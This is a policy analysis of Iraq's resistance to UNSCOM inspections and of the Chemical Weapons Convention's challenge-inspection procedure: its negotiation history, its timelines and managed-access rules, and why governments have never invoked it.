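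Koblentz's argument concerns the late 1990s and works less well for other years, though that does not refute it. Iraq's lies about growth media before 1995 did not protect Saddam's bodyguards. In 2002 Saddam opened his palaces even though the United States was openly planning to overthrow him, presumably because he thought refusing would bring the invasion sooner.

### Officials afraid to tell the truth

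*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) begins with a problem that Iraq created by lying in 1991. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted if it kept denying everything, but each new admission proved that it had lied and made relief less likely.

She also points to a principal-agent problem, in which a boss depends on subordinates whose work he cannot fully see. Saddam could order officials to cooperate, but an official who handed over an embarrassing document might anger him anyway. According to the summary of her seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In an earlier article for War on the Rocks, she described how Iraqi nuclear scientists passed only selected information up to him.

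This explains why Iraq could look guilty when Saddam wanted it to look innocent. An inspector cannot tell a frightened manager burning a file from a government hiding a weapon. But her account does not explain Saddam's own decisions, including the one to end cooperation in 1998. Pauly accepts much of it but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much and the governments making the threats too little.

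### The assurance dilemma

A threat asks its target to choose between complying and being punished. If the target expects punishment either way, it has no reason to comply. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, and it means that making a threat more frightening can make it less effective. He rates the threats and assurances that Iraq faced in eight periods:

| Period | Credibility of the assurance | Severity of the threat | Credibility of the threat | Iraq's response |
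|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Low | Low | High | Refused |
| 1991 | High | High | High | Made concessions |
| 1991–1993 | Medium | High | High | Made concessions |
| 1994 | Low | High | High | Refused |
| 1995 | Medium | Medium | High | Made concessions |
| 1996–1998 | Low | Medium | High | Refused |
| 2002 | Low | High | Higher | Made concessions, though it had no program left to give up |
| 2003 | Lower | Higher | Higher | Refused |

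The threat was always credible, so a lack of credibility cannot explain why Iraq sometimes refused. Iraq made concessions in all three periods when the assurance was medium or high, and refused in four of the five when it was no better than low. In the fifth, 2002, Iraq made concessions, and Pauly says his theory fails that test.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pauly assigned the ratings himself, knowing how Iraq had behaved, and it covers only eight periods. The 1981 row concerns Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor, and there was no public threat beforehand that Iraq could have complied with.

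The recorded meetings are stronger evidence because Saddam was speaking to his own advisers. In August 1991 he complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In early 1995, when UNSCOM reopened questions about missiles, he said a file was not closed if someone was still looking for its key. He later told advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

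American officials gave him good reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official US policy. Ekeus later said that lifting sanctions had been politically untenable for American leaders, which left UNSCOM with nothing to offer.

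Kamel's defection in August 1995 changed what outsiders knew but left American threats much the same, so it allows a sharper test of whether Iraq had been holding out because the pressure was too weak. If so, Iraq should have continued to hold out, especially since international support for sanctions was fading that summer. But within days, the official who dealt with UN inspectors listed what Kamel knew and which parts of it Iraq had not declared, and Iraq then admitted all of it.

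According to Pauly, Iraq consistently admitted what it thought its opponents already knew and hid the rest, because it feared that new revelations would bring more punishment. At a meeting in May 1995, Kamel had advised against admitting that Iraq had put germs into weapons. The fear proved justified when the new admissions surprised the UN and provoked "deep suspicion" of anything Iraq said afterwards, according to a CIA review that Pauly quotes.

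The test is strong evidence against the idea that Iraq only needed a bigger threat. It is less useful for choosing between Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer, because her cheater's dilemma also predicts that a liar will admit what others can already prove. It also does not show that Iraq had become more confident of relief. Pauly raises his rating of the assurance from low in 1994 to medium in 1995, but he records no new American promise.

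The explanations are compatible. Fear of punishment for old lies probably accounts for most of the deception before 1995, and efforts to protect Saddam's guards for most of the blocked searches after that. Frightened officials made both problems worse. The explanation that Iraq was bluffing has the least support.

### Enough transparency to reassure, but not enough to endanger

A 2020 model by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman shows how a state might refuse inspections even when it has nothing to hide and wants a deal. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but whatever it reveals may also help an enemy attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating without giving an enemy too much help.

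The idea can be put in a simplified form. Let *t* be the level of transparency, from 0 (no access) to 1 (full access), and define:

- *c(t)*: the chance that inspectors would catch cheating;
- *k*: the lowest chance of catching it that the other side will accept;
- *r(t)*: the added risk that an enemy overthrows the inspected government by using what inspectors reveal;
- *L*: what that government would lose if it were overthrown;
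- *G*: what it expects to gain from the deal.

A deal requires some value of *t* for which both of these hold:

*c(t)* ≥ *k* and *r(t)* × *L* ≤ *G*

To apply this to Iraq with invented numbers, suppose that full access would give inspectors an 80 percent chance of catching cheating, so *c(t)* = 0.8*t*. It would also add 20 percentage points to the risk of Saddam's overthrow, so *r(t)* = 0.2*t*. If he would lose 100 units by losing power and gain 10 from the end of sanctions, he will accept inspections only while 0.2*t* × 100 ≤ 10, or up to *t* = 0.5. Inspectors would then have a 40 percent chance of catching him cheating. A trusting opponent might accept that, but one that has just read the chicken-farm documents might insist on 90 percent.

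The assurance dilemma lowers *G*. If Saddam thinks there is only a one in five chance that Washington will lift sanctions, the deal is worth 2 units to him instead of 10. The threat of invasion makes admitting inspectors worth more to him. If he thinks refusing them carries a 90 percent chance of being overthrown and admitting them a 60 percent chance, admitting them is worth 30 units.

| Situation | Gain to Saddam | Most transparency he accepts | Chance of catching cheating |
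|---|---|---|---|
| He trusts the promise to lift sanctions | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| He mostly distrusts it | 2 | 0.1 | 8% |
| An invasion force is waiting | 30 | 1 (full access) | 80% |

The last row resembles 2002 and suggests that Saddam could open his palaces without trusting Washington, as long as he believed that refusing was more dangerous. Yet even full access falls short of the 90 percent that his opponent demands. Iraq had destroyed many of the records that could have proved its case, so neither more searching nor a larger army could have provided the missing proof.

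The model treats transparency as a single quantity, but some kinds of inspection reveal far more about weapons than about a government's defenses. UNSCOM accounted for nearly all the missing missiles by having foreign laboratories examine the remains of Iraq's missile engines, without learning Saddam's whereabouts. Its searches of guard barracks found almost nothing about weapons but a good deal that would be useful for planning air strikes.

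## The challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention

While UNSCOM was searching Iraq in 1991 and 1992, diplomats in Geneva were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which would open every member's territory to inspectors. The Security Council had written Iraq's inspection rules for a defeated government, but the governments that wrote the CWC would be subject to its rules themselves. As the treaty neared completion, some of them, including the United States, wanted more protection for their own secrets.

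### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush brought an American draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Under the draft, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours to any suspected site that a government owned or controlled, and the government could not refuse. The Soviet Union objected that this would expose nearly every building in a socialist country but exempt most American companies, which were private. Some American allies also found the idea too intrusive. The draft still became the basis of the negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and on 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal.

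The American proposal carried no risk for Washington as long as Moscow refused it. Once Moscow stopped refusing, the United States had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at its own nuclear weapons plants and intelligence sites. On 15 July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker system. Ten days later a British member of parliament asked whether his government still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". According to Hansard (1991), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" were still essential, which did not answer the question.

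The United States most likely dropped its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections to protect secrets. In a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the international lawyer Masahiko Asada reports that it also insisted on a clause allowing for constitutional limits on searches. It may also have wanted to get the treaty finished. Opponents of the treaty complained in a Heritage Foundation brief, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, that dropping the demand had helped speed up the negotiations.

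Governments were still far apart in June 1992, when the chairman of the talks set out their positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992) on the draft treaty:

| Issue | Strictest position | Most protective position | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the host to prepare | A few hours | 144 hours, with one suggestion of six months | 48 hours normally, 120 at most |
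| Access to the site | Nearly unrestricted | In exceptional cases, only a flight over it | Managed access, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets |
| Council's power beforehand | None | A two-thirds vote needed to go ahead | A three-quarters vote needed to stop it |

Some delegations also wanted a quota on challenge inspections, to protect members from too many requests. Others feared that a quota would make the inspections look routine, and the treaty does not set one.

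In 1989 Britain proposed a milder kind of inspection, "ad hoc" visits that any member could request without accusing anyone of a violation. Pakistan called such visits "disguised challenge inspections", and according to Asada, developing countries did not want more inspectors at their industrial sites. The negotiators dropped the idea, which left a wide gap between routine visits to declared plants and inspections that implied an accusation.

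*The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, a British official's recollection (Walker, 2022), dates agreement on the final text to September 1992. The treaty came into force on 29 April 1997.

### What Britain learned by inspecting itself

Britain had spent two years testing whether it could let inspectors into its most secret sites without giving away the secrets. Hansard (1990) records that the British defense ministry held six practice challenge inspections at government facilities. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, described them in *Inspections on Request* (1990).

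The early practice inspections went badly. Inspectors had to argue for every bit of access, and when they got into a building and found it empty, they grew more suspicious. The hosts then tried a method called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20 percent of the bunkers in a high-security area. The inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features in the chosen bunkers, and someone checked that the staff carried nothing out.

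The hosts used the same method at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. They divided one building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of them. In each zone, the hosts put shrouds over sensitive equipment, and each covered object was too small to hide anything that mattered under the treaty. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out what the building was for.

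Cooper thought that the free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. This is too strong. Suppose that inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random and recognize any chemical weapons in the zones they enter. If *m* zones contain such weapons, the chance of finding some is:

1 − (number of ways to choose 8 zones from the 40 − *m* clean ones) ÷ (number of ways to choose 8 from all 40)

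| Zones with chemical weapons | Chance of finding some |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

The method would probably expose a large stock spread around the building. A host that had time to move everything into one room would escape detection four times out of five. A one-in-five risk of public exposure might still deter a government, but a clean result would be weak evidence that it had nothing to hide.

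### One inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the CWC establishes the right to request a challenge inspection, and Part X of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes in detail an invented case that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in May 2002. In it, the United States suspects that a fertilizer and herbicide complex in the fictional country of Erehwon is making chemical weapons.

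A government requests a challenge inspection by writing to the members of the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. The request must name the country and the airport or other point of entry, describe the size and type of site, and explain the suspected violation and the information behind it. The treaty sets no standard of proof. The government can give the site's location later. It may also check that inspectors are available before filing the request, so that it doesn't alert the other country and then have to wait for a team.

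The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only on the ground that the request is "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection proceeds if any nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it. Erehwon does not get 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can block an inspection order.

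At 4:00 on Tuesday morning the OPCW tells Erehwon which site it wants to inspect. The treaty requires this notice at least 12 hours before the team is due. The OPCW has no aircraft and cannot find enough seats on commercial flights, so four inspectors land at 5:00 that afternoon and the other 26 arrive the next day.

The two sides then have to agree on the perimeter, the line around the area the inspectors may search. The requested line must run at least ten meters outside any building or security fence. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose another line, which must enclose the whole of the requested area. A wider line keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it gives a cheating host more places to hide things. The host must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate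 there for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's line stands. The host must still give access inside the line originally requested, so the dispute can delay the search without reducing the area the host must open.

Erehwon proposes its own perimeter on Wednesday morning and settles it that evening. The team reaches the site at 2:00 on Thursday morning, 33 hours after the first inspectors landed.

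In the meantime, the host must record vehicles leaving the site, using logs, photographs or video, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They can photograph traffic, ask to look inside departing trucks and take air, soil and wastewater samples within 50 meters outside the perimeter. They cannot search people or private cars as they leave, so an employee can still take files off the site.

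Before entry, the host briefs the inspectors on the layout, safety rules and any areas it considers sensitive. Erehwon then makes them wait until 5:00 on Sunday morning, 108 hours after the first inspectors landed, though the perimeter dispute ended on Wednesday. The annex requires access "as soon as possible" and sets 108 hours as the outer limit, so Erehwon's claim to the full period looks weak. But Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense also considered the full 108 hours an absolute right.

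Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to more. Erehwon sends its workers home, which leaves the inspectors almost nobody to interview, and the keys to several buildings are hard to find. It also refuses to let them sample drums that seem to contain chemical waste and offers wastewater samples instead.

Sampling takes up much of the inspection time. The OPCW estimated that a team could analyze no more than about seven samples on site. To have results before leaving, inspectors should collect samples within the first 36 hours, at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. They will often have to choose what to sample before they have seen most of the buildings.

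The inspectors leave on Wednesday afternoon. They owe the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days. The inspectors must state in it how much access the host gave and whether this was enough, so a host that obstructs them should expect the report to include that.

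After an inspection, the Council must review the report and "address" any concerns, but the treaty is unclear about who decides whether the host violated it. Trapp infers from the Council's voting rules that the Council can decide, though according to Asada the United States had strongly opposed giving it that power. In the hypothetical Erehwon case, the inspectors find no banned chemicals but leave with unanswered questions, and Erehwon demands damages from the United States.

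### The longest lawful delay

The figure of 108 hours comes from adding the two longest stages of a perimeter dispute. With the minimum notice, the longest delay a host can lawfully impose is:

- from notice of the site to the team's arrival in the country: 12 hours;
- from arrival in the country to arrival at the site: 36 hours;
- from arrival at the site to entry: 72 hours;
- total: 120 hours, or five days.

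The 12 hours' notice is a minimum, so an earlier warning or a delayed flight makes the total longer. Erehwon has 121 hours, but it probably hears of the request from a Council member on Monday, which would give it about 141. It does not yet have the site's coordinates then, but if it is making nerve agent, it can probably guess which site the inspectors want to see.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets much stricter time limits for most declared facilities. The host has 24 hours to bring inspectors to the site and up to three hours for the briefing, so the longest delay is 12 + 24 + 3 = 39 hours. A government can therefore gain time by not declaring a site.

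How much the five-day delay matters depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Asada cites arms control experts who thought the delay tolerable because traces of chemical production are very hard to remove. Modern equipment can detect an agent in the vessel used to make it even after thorough washing, but Asada points out that inspectors must first get access to the vessel.

Finished weapons are easier to move. During the negotiations, some officials considered one metric ton of agent militarily significant. A ton of nerve agent fills about five oil drums. For the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to watch the exits, and for the next 24 the host may be the only one watching. One truck could take the drums away before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors might still find traces where the drums had stood, but they could no longer prove how much agent had been there.

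### What a host may cover up

Once the inspectors are inside, managed access governs what they see. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows the host to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronics;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- limit sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the products they break down into, are present;
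- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

The host may use these measures only to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it withholds anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

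Both sides have to negotiate the details, and a host can abuse almost every item on the list. In the Erehwon exercise, officials let the inspectors enter only five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen by number, and the rooms were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed a high-security area down a hallway and asked to see it, but the officials said the random choice had already been made. Some of the experts thought this misused random selection, which works best for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. Several wanted inspectors to walk through the whole building first, with the doors open, and then choose rooms.

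The limits on sample analysis are an even bigger problem. The OPCW uses "blinding" software that hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, it shows only whether a chemical from the treaty's most restricted list is present, not which one. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses new poisons that are not on the lists, although the treaty bans those too. Tucker suggests that inspectors offer to do the full analysis in front of the host, so that the host can see what they learn.

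Managed access works well only when the host wants to prove its innocence. A British official told the same workshop that inspectors could have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, but he was describing exercises in which his government had nothing to hide and had planned for the inspectors' arrival. In practice inspections at American military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible.

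### The constitutional clause and the American law of 1998

Under paragraph 41 of Part X, a host must allow "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights or searches and seizures. The United States insisted on this clause. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from unreasonable searches and normally requires a warrant, which a judge may refuse to grant.

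A state generally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but the clause explicitly allows for constitutional law. Asada concludes that a government that cannot get a warrant in time does not break the treaty by giving less than full access. The government must still negotiate whatever access it can give and offer other evidence. It also may not use the clause to conceal a violation, though inspectors outside a locked building would have trouble showing that it was doing so.

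In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty in the United States. Three of its provisions limit what inspectors can do:

- If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal warrant. A site with three unwilling owners needs three warrants.
- The president may refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".
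- Nobody may send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

Paragraph 41 makes the warrant requirement largely compatible with the treaty, but the requirement could still defeat an inspection. A criminal warrant requires probable cause that a search will find evidence of a crime, while a challenge inspection requires only a concern about compliance. A judge could therefore refuse a search that the Council had not blocked. The requirement should not affect government weapons laboratories, because the Fourth Amendment protects private owners from the government and gives federal agencies no such protection. Japan takes a different approach and fines owners who refuse, which Asada thinks leaves more room for an inspection to fail than a warrant system does.

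The president's power to refuse an inspection has no basis in the treaty. Part X lets a host protect national security by managing access, but the host still has to let inspectors in. Asada argues that the United States did not break the treaty by passing the law, and would break it only if a president used this power. This reading is sound, since the treaty requires the United States to admit inspectors and a president might never turn any away. But the law gives other governments good reason to doubt that the United States would accept an inspection it disliked.

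The ban on exporting samples is also hard to reconcile with the treaty's purpose. In the Erehwon exercise, the Director-General told the team to bring duplicates of important samples back to headquarters for a second analysis. Samples that might contain an unlisted poison would have to go to an outside laboratory, because the blinding software cannot detect one. An American laboratory approved by the OPCW could do the chemistry well, but other governments would have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion. UNSCOM avoided this problem by sending the remains of Iraqi missile engines to laboratories in three countries.

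### Compared with UNSCOM

The five parts of access show how much of UNSCOM's legal power the negotiators gave up:

| Part of access | UNSCOM in Iraq | CWC challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before entry | No notice required | Up to 120 hours |
| Places open | Any site | Any site under a member's control, within an agreed perimeter and under managed access |
| People | Interviews, with no guarantee of privacy | Interviews, with the host's representatives present |
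| Records and samples | Inspectors could copy or remove them and send samples abroad | The host may withhold unrelated papers and limit sample analysis |
| Freedom from surveillance | Own radio and satellite links, but no express ban on bugging | Secure link to headquarters, but the host assigns the team's radio frequencies |

The most important difference is the length of the delay. Iraq provoked a crisis in 1996 by keeping inspectors outside a ministry for 18 hours. A CWC member can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for more than four days after they land without breaking any rule.

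The CWC's inspectors do about as well as UNSCOM's on the range of places they can demand to see. No palace, barracks or nuclear plant is exempt, and the right extends to military bases abroad. Asada points out that Cuba could request an inspection of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and that the United States would be legally bound to accept it. (A base in a country outside the treaty is harder to reach.)

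The CWC also protects the host much better against spying. Unlike UNSCOM, which relied on borrowed experts, the OPCW sends only its own staff, and no citizen of the accusing or the accused state may join the team. Inspectors may not seek information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they must not keep any they collect by accident.

The main exception is the observer from the accusing government, who can talk to the inspectors and stay in contact with an embassy throughout. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had a list of secrets to find out. The hosts shut him in a small room, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. In a real inspection, the host can refuse to accept an observer, but the inspectors will record the refusal in their report.

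## Why governments have not requested a challenge inspection

No member of the CWC has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that none did so between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, and no request had come to light by early December 2026. That September, The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) still described a challenge inspection of Sudan as something any member could trigger.

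Governments have repeatedly accused one another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention since its early years, but each accuser has chosen a response other than a challenge inspection.

### Accusations against Iran, the United States, Russia and Sudan

In 2000 the United States said publicly that Iran was still making chemical weapons and held "several thousand metric tons" of agent. The figure comes from *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article by Greengarden, a law student. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, told the Conference on Disarmament that a challenge inspection might sometimes be "the most appropriate mechanism" for such concerns. The United States never requested one, and Tucker suggested that it may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence.

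Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at the Guantánamo Bay naval base. It knew exactly where the base was, and by 2002 it had a seat on the Executive Council, but it did not request a challenge inspection. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason, since the United States could have demanded to see Cuban laboratories in return.

On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of killing the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a rare neurotoxin. Russia dismissed the accusation as "absurd insinuations", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). In March a German diplomat, Nikolaus Korczynski, told the Council that the poisoning revealed a second undeclared Russian weapons program, besides the one that had produced the nerve agent Novichok. He asked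 only for answers, not for a challenge inspection (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, 2026).

Although challenge inspections exist to investigate undeclared programs, governments have not requested one, most likely because a request has to direct inspectors to a particular site. The poisoning of a prisoner shows that somebody made or bought the poison, but provides little evidence of which laboratory in a very large country was involved.

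The United States determined in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with a paramilitary force. The United States imposed sanctions, and Sudan complained that Washington had not raised the charge through the OPCW (Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*). That October, Human Rights Watch urged CWC members to support an investigation that included a challenge inspection (*Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*, 2025).

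Instead, the United States kept asking Sudan to cooperate. In March 2026 it called on Sudan to declare its munitions and hinted that Sudan's seat on the Council was at risk (United States, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use (Sudan)*, 2026). In July it demanded "unhindered, transparent access" for the OPCW and added more sanctions. Sudan replied that its own committee had found no evidence and that Washington had ignored an invitation to send American experts (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026).

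By September, American newspapers had reported that Sudan's army had a secret stockpile and had tested bombs in the desert (The National, *Former watchdog officials further reveal Sudan Armed Forces use of chemical weapons*, 2026). In November, Sudan lost its place in Africa's next group of Council members (Matiashe, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, 2026), but still no government requested an inspection.

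The American sanctions required only a finding under American law, which Washington could make without publishing its evidence. An inspection that found nothing would have put that finding in doubt. But Sudan had said it was ready to let the OPCW check the charge (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*), and a request would have been an easy way to find out whether Sudan meant it.

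### Missiles instead of inspectors in Syria, April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus, and killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program, including 76 missiles at the Barzah research center.

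OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah the previous November and seen nothing that broke the treaty. Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at the environmental group Green Cross International, asked why governments that knew enough to bomb the site had not requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden argues that they should have. The OPCW's earlier visits were a poor test, because Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first one and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning, included an American observer and recorded vehicles leaving the site.

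Lack of time was not a good reason to choose missiles. If the three governments had filed a request on 8 April, Syria could have delayed entry for up to five days, and the inspectors could then have spent up to 84 hours inside. Even with both limits used in full, they would have finished by about 17 April, three days after the strikes. Fighting might have held them up for longer, though. The OPCW team investigating the Douma attack could not enter the town until almost a week after it reached Syria.

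A better reason is that an inspection might have proved little. Chlorine has many lawful uses, including making medicines, so inspectors who found cylinders of it at Barzah would still have had to show what they were for. The three governments also wanted to punish the attack and deter another, which an inspection could not do. But the strikes made it much harder to learn what Barzah had been used for. Its scientists said they had been developing medicines, and showed reporters a package of anti-venom from the site.

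### The Yin He affair

The United States had already learned that a mistaken accusation can do harm. In July 1993, six months after the CWC opened for signature, it said the Chinese container ship *Yin He* was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, both ingredients for poison gas, to Iran. China denied it. American warships and aircraft tracked the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks, unable to unload in the Gulf.

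China eventually agreed to a search at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese officials inspected the cargo with advice from American experts, and by early September they had established that neither chemical was aboard. China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused both, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

A ship is about the best place for an accuser to search. It is a closed space, and the US Navy had watched this one for weeks, so Washington could hardly claim that the crew had secretly moved the cargo. The search settled the question and showed publicly that American intelligence had been wrong.

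### The accuser's calculation

A challenge inspection can also backfire when the accuser is right. The host may have up to five days to move a stockpile, and if the inspectors then find nothing, the host can present the result as proof of innocence. Laura Holgate, who worked on weapons of mass destruction in the Obama White House, similarly said of OPCW investigations in Syria that if inspectors found nothing, Russia would use this to discredit the organization.

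A government that requests an inspection may also expose its sources, because it has to explain the information behind its suspicion. In the Erehwon exercise of 2002, the American case rested on satellite images, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers, and a pediatrician who had met a worker from the plant. If Washington had included all this in its request, Erehwon would have learned that its telephones were tapped and could have started looking for the worker. Greengarden thinks that phone videos of attacks now make secret sources less necessary. That is true for proving an attack, but a video of a gas cloud does not show where the gas was made.

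The accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. Greengarden suggests that several governments file a request jointly so that no single one becomes the target, and he expects the Council to block a baseless request made in retaliation. He is too confident that it would, because blocking any request, sincere or spiteful, takes 31 of the Council's 41 votes.

For the same reason, the Council is a small obstacle to the United States and its allies. In 2018 twelve Council members condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, enough to prevent the Council from blocking a request. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the Council for 2027–2029. Its envoy complained that countries with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, according to Sputnik's *俄常駐代表：禁止化學武器組織執行理事會中超三分之一的席位由擁有共同軍事利益的國家佔據* (2026). If he is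 right, those countries have at least 14 seats, and nobody could get the 31 votes needed to block their request.

An example with invented numbers shows which of these dangers matters most. Suppose an accuser is 80 percent sure that a state is violating the treaty, and there is a 5 percent chance that the Council will block the request. If the state is guilty, inspectors have a 30 percent chance of proving it. The accuser gains 100 points if they find proof, loses 30 if they search without finding it, and loses 20 if the request is blocked. Whatever the result, the accuser also loses an average of 10 points from exposed sources and retaliation.

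| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council blocks the request | 5% | −20 | −1.0 |
| The state is guilty and inspectors prove it | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 22.8% | +100 | +22.8 |
| The state is guilty but inspectors find no proof | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 53.2% | −30 | −16.0 |
| The state is innocent | 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% | −30 | −5.7 |
| Exposed sources and retaliation | Always | −10 | −10.0 |
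| **Total** | | | **−9.9** |

Doing nothing scores zero, so the accuser does better by not requesting an inspection, even though its accusation is probably right. A search that finds no proof should lower the accuser's estimate of the chance that the state is guilty only from 80 percent to 53.2 ÷ (53.2 + 19), or about 74 percent. But other governments may treat the result as an acquittal.

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

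| Change | Value of a request |
|---|---|
| None | −10 |
| The Council cannot block the request | −9 |
| The accuser is certain of the state's guilt | −2 |
| No exposed sources and no retaliation | 0 |
| The accuser can punish without proof, so proof is worth only 50 | −21 |
| Inspectors have a 60 percent chance of proving guilt | +20 |

In this example the blocking vote hardly matters, and even certainty does not justify a request. The chance of finding proof matters far more, and a request becomes worthwhile once that chance passes about 40 percent. An accuser that can impose sanctions or launch missiles on its own has even less reason to ask for an inspection, which fits American behavior toward Sudan and Syria.

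The example leaves out the possibility that the accused state refuses to admit the inspectors. Greengarden worries that a refusal by Syria would have damaged the whole system. But a refusal might have suited the accusers, because refusing is itself a violation and makes a state look guilty.

### What governments do instead

The mildest option is a request for clarification under Article IX of the CWC. One member can question another directly or through the Council, and the other has ten days to answer. The five governments that accused Russia over Navalny sent their questions through the Council on 5 March 2026. Russia replied on 13 March, and France sent another letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Mauritania used the same procedure in June 2025 to ask the Council to take up the reports about Sudan (Mauritania's *Note Verbale* (2025)).

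A government can answer on time without revealing anything, and it can also ask questions of its own. After 45 states questioned Russia in October 2021 about an attempt to poison Navalny, Russia (2021) sent questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, then circulated an assessment of their replies.

Members disagree about whether they must consult each other before requesting a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state may request one only after it has exhausted consultations. The European Union replies that Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. The drafting history supports the EU, because negotiators replaced the words "shall make every effort" with the weaker "should, whenever possible, first make every effort".

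Governments can also invite the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which its experts collect samples and identify a chemical. Germany did this in September 2020, and laboratories confirmed that Navalny had been exposed to a Novichok agent. Russia approached the OPCW about its own visit that October but would not accept the terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. Ukraine has received several visits since 2024. The treaty bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, and FDD (2025), an American think tank, treats the results of these visits as confirmation that Russia used them at the front. But finding such an agent in a sample does not by itself show who used it. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same kind of violation and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to Fenin (2026) in *Следствие везли*.

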